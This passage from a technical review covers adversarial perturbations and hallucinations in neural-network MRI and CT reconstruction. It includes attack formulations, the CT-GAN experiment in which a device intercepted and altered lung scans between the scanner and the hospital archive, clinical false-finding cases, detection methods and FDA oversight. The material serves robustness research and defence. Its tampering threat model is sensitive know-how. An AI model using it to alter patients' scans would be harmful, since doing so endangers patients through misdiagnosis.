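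The networks' designs also matter. Two unrolled networks in the CT study differed by almost a factor of five in the largest amplification found, although both had data-consistency steps. Genzel and colleagues explicitly do not claim that every network is stable. An average over neural networks would therefore depend mainly on which networks a study included.

### Points of agreement and dispute

Researchers who attacked classical methods directly agree that these methods are vulnerable too, and that a fair comparison needs a separate attack on each method. The null-space bound also suggests that no accurate method is immune. Even a robust reconstruction does not protect an automated diagnosis that follows it. When Genzel and colleagues added a digit classifier to several reconstruction methods, small perturbations made the classifier misread digits that people could still recognise. This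 happened with both network reconstructions and TV minimisation.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reviewed the dispute in 2026 and found no consensus on which kind of method is more fragile overall, although it describes most of the literature as favouring classical methods. Much of that support comes from theory, in particular the error bounds of compressed sensing. Images of real knees and lungs are only roughly sparse, so experiments are more informative for them than the theory. The experiments favour networks in MRI and classical methods in low-dose CT.

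It is also unclear whether this split reflects a real difference between the two kinds of scan. The MRI and CT studies used different networks, training noise and attacks, and any of these could have caused the split. Most of the networks also date from before 2022. To separate the causes, researchers would need to train the same designs for both kinds of scan with matched noise, and continue each attack until more steps no longer increased the error. They would also need to compare the networks with a classical method at equal accuracy on clean data, since a method can always gain stability by blurring the image.

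## Do worst-case perturbations matter in real scans?

Nobody searches for harmful perturbations during an ordinary scan, but one could still enter a patient's data if somebody added it deliberately, or if an ordinary imperfection such as noise or movement happened to have the same effect. There is no sign that anyone has tampered with raw data in this way. Random noise is very unlikely to have this effect, but small movements are harder to rule out.

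### Tampering with scans

To attack the reconstruction itself, someone would have to change the k-space data or the sinogram before the scanner's computer turns it into an image. This requires access to that computer or to its connection with the detectors. The attacker would also need a copy of the reconstruction network, or a similar network, to compute the perturbation. Time is less of an obstacle because an attacker could prepare the perturbation in advance. In the low-dose CT experiments by Gandikota and colleagues, perturbations shared across images did almost the same damage to new patients' images.

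Changing the finished image is much easier. Hospitals keep scans on a central server, the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and radiologists open them from there. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) trained generative networks to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it. In an authorised test at a hospital, they connected a small device that intercepted and altered scans. According to SecurityWeek, the device sat between the scanner's workstation and the PACS network, so it did not alter the raw data.

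Three radiologists then read 70 altered and 30 authentic scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and declared 94% of those with a removed tumour healthy. After learning about the attack, they still misdiagnosed 60% and 87%, respectively.

Someone with this kind of access does not need an adversarial perturbation, and min-max training would not stop them. Attacking the raw data might help if the scanner digitally signed every image it produced, because a false image reconstructed from altered data would carry a valid signature. But an attacker who controls the scanner's computer could probably also alter the image before the scanner signed it.

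Kelly, Quinn and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* (2023) that no attack like the one in *CT-GAN* had yet happened. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, an article on deepfakes aimed at doctors, also presents fake scans in a hospital archive as hypothetical. Both discuss finished images, and there seems to be no public case of tampering with raw data.

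### Realistic noise and small rotations

Without an attacker, the danger comes from ordinary errors. Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, restricted their attacks to noise about as strong as a scanner's own and to small rotations of the patient. They aimed both at the parts of fastMRI knee images that annotators had marked as abnormal. If $S$ keeps only the pixels in the marked region, the noise attack is

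$$\max_\delta \|S\,(f(y+\delta)-x)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \eta\,\|y_i\|_2 \ \text{ for every coil } i$$

with $\eta$ up to 2.5%. The search took 10 steps of projected gradient ascent. The targets were a U-Net and E2E-VarNet at fourfold and eightfold acceleration, both in reduced versions that fitted the available GPUs.

An attack on the marked region did much more damage there than an attack of the same strength on the whole image. This may explain why Genzel and colleagues, who attacked whole images, found medically important regions largely unaffected.

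Morshuis and colleagues examined some of the images with a senior radiologist. One fully sampled scan showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. With 2% adversarial noise at eightfold acceleration, the sprain could be mistaken for an acute injury in the U-Net's image and for an old tear in E2E-VarNet's. In another knee, the attack made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a doctor might miss the rupture. The two networks lost quality at a similar rate as the noise increased, although only E2E-VarNet has data-consistency steps.

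Morshuis and colleagues measured the real noise in the background of the scans and found it about as strong as their perturbations. They consider it plausible that similar noise could occur in practice. However, the perturbations are realistic only in strength, because they optimised each one for one image and one injury. Random noise of the same norm typically has only $1/\sqrt{m}$ of that norm along any given direction.

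The rotations are a better model of what happens in a hospital. A rotation has only one parameter, so Morshuis and colleagues didn't need a gradient search and instead tried all 101 angles from −5° to 5° in steps of 0.1°. For each angle, they rotated the data, reconstructed an image from the undersampled version and rotated the result back. The rotations did less damage on average than adversarial noise, but a patient who lies slightly askew has a fair chance of being near a harmful angle.

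In one example, rotations over a range of angles clearly lowered the SSIM. At the worst angle, −4.9°, the U-Net blurred a sprained ligament enough that a doctor might diagnose a tear. The same rotation barely affected the fully sampled image, so the rotation itself did not cause the blur. The paper shows the full curve of SSIM against angle for only this image, although an average over all angles and patients would better measure the real risk. Developers could also protect against this error with little effort by randomly rotating the training images.

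### Inserting a chosen line

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried to make networks draw something specific. The attack in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* starts from the network's own reconstruction $f(y)$ and adds a short white line in the centre, which gives a target image $t$. It then minimises

$$\frac{\|M(f(y+\delta)-t)\|_2^2}{|M|} + \frac{\|(1-M)(f(y+\delta)-f(y))\|_2^2}{|1-M|}$$

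where $M$ keeps the pixels in the region of the line, $1-M$ keeps all the others, and the denominators count the pixels in each region. The first term rewards drawing the line, and the other penalises any change elsewhere. Neither term contains the true image, so the attack would also work on a scan for which no complete data exist.

The attack can change only the real part of each k-space entry, by at most 0.000001. The search takes 150 steps, each a tenth of that size. The table compares clean and attacked versions of the same scan after zero-filling and after reconstruction by the network, with PSNR in decibels.

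| Network | fastMRI data | PSNR, zero-filled | PSNR, reconstructed | SSIM, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net | single-coil knee | 55.6 | 34.2 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | multi-coil knee | 50.4 | 28.5 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | multi-coil brain | 61.7 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet | multi-coil knee | 50.7 | 31.7 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet | multi-coil brain | 60.1 | 41.7 | 0.98 |

The most striking result is the U-Net's drop of 35.7 decibels on brain scans, which corresponds to a roughly 60-fold amplification of the perturbation, compared with about eightfold for E2E-VarNet on the same kind of scan.

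These numbers are better evidence of general instability than of control over the image. A short line can lower the SSIM only in the small windows that touch it, so an average of 0.68 means the attack damaged much of the image. Buğday and colleagues confirm that the distortions often spread far beyond the line. In brain scans, the distortions tended to resemble folds that did not exist, and in knee scans, they changed the shape of the joint.

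Buğday and colleagues also take the final value of the objective, around $10^{-8}$ or less, as a sign of success, but whether that value is small depends on the units. In the single-coil scans, a PSNR of 55.6 decibels means that the typical pixel changed by about 1/600 of the maximum brightness. With the usual scaling of the Fourier transform, the budget limits that typical change to 0.000001, so the maximum brightness is at most about 0.0006. A mean squared error of $10^{-8}$ is a typical error of 0.0001, which is at least a sixth of the maximum. Counting how often readers could see the line would have been more informative.

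The paper's experiments do not establish its conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise "purely as a result of noise". Every perturbation in them was optimised, and the paper reports no test with random noise of the same size. Such a test would have needed almost no extra computation, because the search starts from a random perturbation within the budget, and the reconstruction before the first step already shows the effect of random noise. That effect is probably very small, since fastMRI scans contain real scanner noise and the same networks normally reconstruct them well.

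### Errors in real patients

Networks can produce false features without any attacker. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an error that is plausible to the person using the image. Under this definition, a false ligament tear is a hallucination, but AUTOMAP's nonphysical artefacts are not, because any radiologist would recognise them as errors. A hallucination is impactful if it makes the device worse at its task, and benign if it does not. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, but their papers do not represent its policy.

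Doctors can compensate for errors they recognise, so it matters whether an error looks plausible. A network whose errors look plausible could harm more patients than a classical method, even if it makes fewer harmful errors. Granstedt and colleagues point out that searches for worst-case perturbations reveal instability but do not measure how plausible the errors look. They prefer to test how well people or algorithms perform a medical task with the images.

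*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from a hospital in Bern. A 30-year-old man with hip pain had a conventional scan and a faster one reconstructed by Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost software. The conventional scan showed a healthy joint, but at least 11 consecutive images from the faster scan falsely showed cartilage peeling away from the bone and a diffuse cartilage defect.

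The case does not prove that the network alone was responsible. The faster scan used more undersampling, one average instead of two, and pixels with less than a quarter of the area, so the scanner recorded much less signal per pixel. Bosbach and colleagues do not show a conventional reconstruction of the same fast data, which would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of the measurements.

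*Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger study by Jensen and colleagues on CT scans of liver metastases. Readers found 159 of 161 lesions in standard-dose images from filtered back-projection, but only 136 in reduced-dose images from a network. Yet they rated the network's images higher for quality. This study has a similar limitation, because the lower dose may have caused some or all of the misses.

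Other clinical results are more reassuring. According to Radiology Business' *Deep learning slashes real-world MRI scan times*, Johnson and colleagues used deep learning to shorten knee scans from about 10 minutes to five and a half in 170 patients, and concluded that it works reliably in practice. *Clinical implementation of sixfold accelerated deep learning* describes a stricter test that compares fast knee scans with what surgeons found inside the joint. For accelerated scans of this kind, AuntMinnieEurope reports a sensitivity of 100% for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, 90% for the medial meniscus and 76% for the lateral meniscus. Conventional MRI also misses some tears, so we cannot tell from these figures alone whether the network caused any of the misses.

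### Detecting unreliable reconstructions

Standard quality scores detect local errors poorly, even when a complete scan is available for comparison. Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a brain scan. The lesion disappeared from a U-Net's image at eightfold acceleration, yet this image had a lower overall error than a conventional reconstruction at fourfold acceleration that still showed the lesion.

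Comparing small patches works better. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, cut the reconstruction and a reference image into matching patches and calculate how well they agree at each level of detail $q$:

$$\text{FRC}(q) = \frac{\sum F_1 F_2^*}{\sqrt{\sum |F_1|^2 \sum |F_2|^2}}$$

Here $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the Fourier coefficients of the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over a ring of coefficients with about the same frequency. The score is near 1 where the patches match. The method flags a patch if the score drops below a set level at too low a frequency. The researchers derive the cut-off from known hallucinations. The table shows the results for 196 patches from four brain scans of children. The U-Net was trained on scans of adults.

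| Reconstruction | Acceleration | PSNR (dB) | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | none | 30.5 | 1% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | twofold | 29.2 | 11% |
| Inverse Fourier transform | threefold | 27.7 | 31% |
| U-Net | threefold | 28.2 | 22% |
| TV minimisation | threefold | 28.1 | 21% |

The U-Net's PSNR was only 2.4 decibels below that of the complete scan, but the method flagged 43 of the U-Net's patches and only two of the complete scan's. TV minimisation did no better than the U-Net. Not all flagged patches contain hallucinations, because ordinary undersampling artefacts also trigger the method. It also missed some false features that Kc and colleagues found.

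Hospitals usually have no complete scan to compare a reconstruction with. Buğday and colleagues considered someone who contaminates part of a collection of raw data, and tried to find the altered scans by comparing the network's reconstruction with one from TV minimisation. They expected TV minimisation not to hallucinate, so a large difference between the two should have indicated an altered scan. But the PSNR, SSIM and error values for clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely. A likely reason is that the two methods already differ so much on clean scans that the additional difference from an attack is hard to detect.

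Another approach is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, replace some of a trained network's weights with ranges, which gives a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for every pixel. Training minimises

$$\|\max(x-u,0)\|_2^2 + \|\max(l-x,0)\|_2^2 + \beta\|u-l\|_1$$

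The first two terms penalise limits that exclude the true value, and the last keeps the range narrow. A wide range means the pixel's value is uncertain. They compared this estimate with two others, one from running the network repeatedly with random units switched off (dropout) and one from training it to predict its own variance. The table shows how strongly changes in each estimate correlated with the damage from an attack, or with the location of an unfamiliar feature, which in CT was the silhouette of a dove.

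| Estimate | Noise removal, attack | Noise removal, unfamiliar feature | Limited-angle CT, attack | Limited-angle CT, unfamiliar feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval network | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Dropout | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Predicted variance | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.34 |

The interval network did best in three of the four tests. However, the correlations use the difference between the uncertainty maps with and without the attack or feature, and a hospital would have only one of these maps. The CT test images also came from a single patient, and the attacks were not designed to keep the uncertainty low.

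Buğday and colleagues did not test trained detectors, because attackers have repeatedly learned to evade them in image classification. This is a good reason not to rely on a detector against tampering, but it matters less for accidental errors, since noise and movement do not adapt to the detector.

### How regulators test reconstruction software

In the United States, most imaging devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Delfino and colleagues, many reconstruction products are approved for very general uses, such as producing images of the whole body. Manufacturers support these uses with laboratory measurements, sample images and overall ratings of quality. They generally don't have to show how well doctors can find a particular disease unless they want to advertise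 the product for that purpose. They must monitor and report adverse events after approval, but Delfino and colleagues mention no requirement to test worst-case perturbations.

FDA offers developers some relevant tests, including the patch comparison by Kc and colleagues, which it added to its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* in September 2025 for use during product development. The comparison needs a reference image, so it cannot check a patient's scan as it happens. Tools in the catalog are not official standards, and according to FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog*, the agency has not evaluated whether they suit any specific use.

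At least one test in the catalogue is controversial. It uses a statistical model in place of a human reader to measure how well faint objects show up in CT images. PEER's *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025), which the advocacy group filed on behalf of itself and an FDA scientist, calls that model unreliable and unfalsifiable.

FDA's newer guidance on AI covers the development of devices more than attacks on reconstruction. Its non-binding draft from January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends managing risks over a product's whole life (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Guidance from January 2026 relaxed the rules for some decision-support software, but programs that remove noise from images still count as medical devices, according to Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find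 opening in updated FDA guidance*.

Manufacturers can also agree in advance on a plan for future changes to a product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the August 2025 final guidance on such plans, which is likewise non-binding. If a plan allows retraining, the manufacturer would have to repeat any robustness tests after each update, because the new network may be sensitive to different perturbations than the old one.
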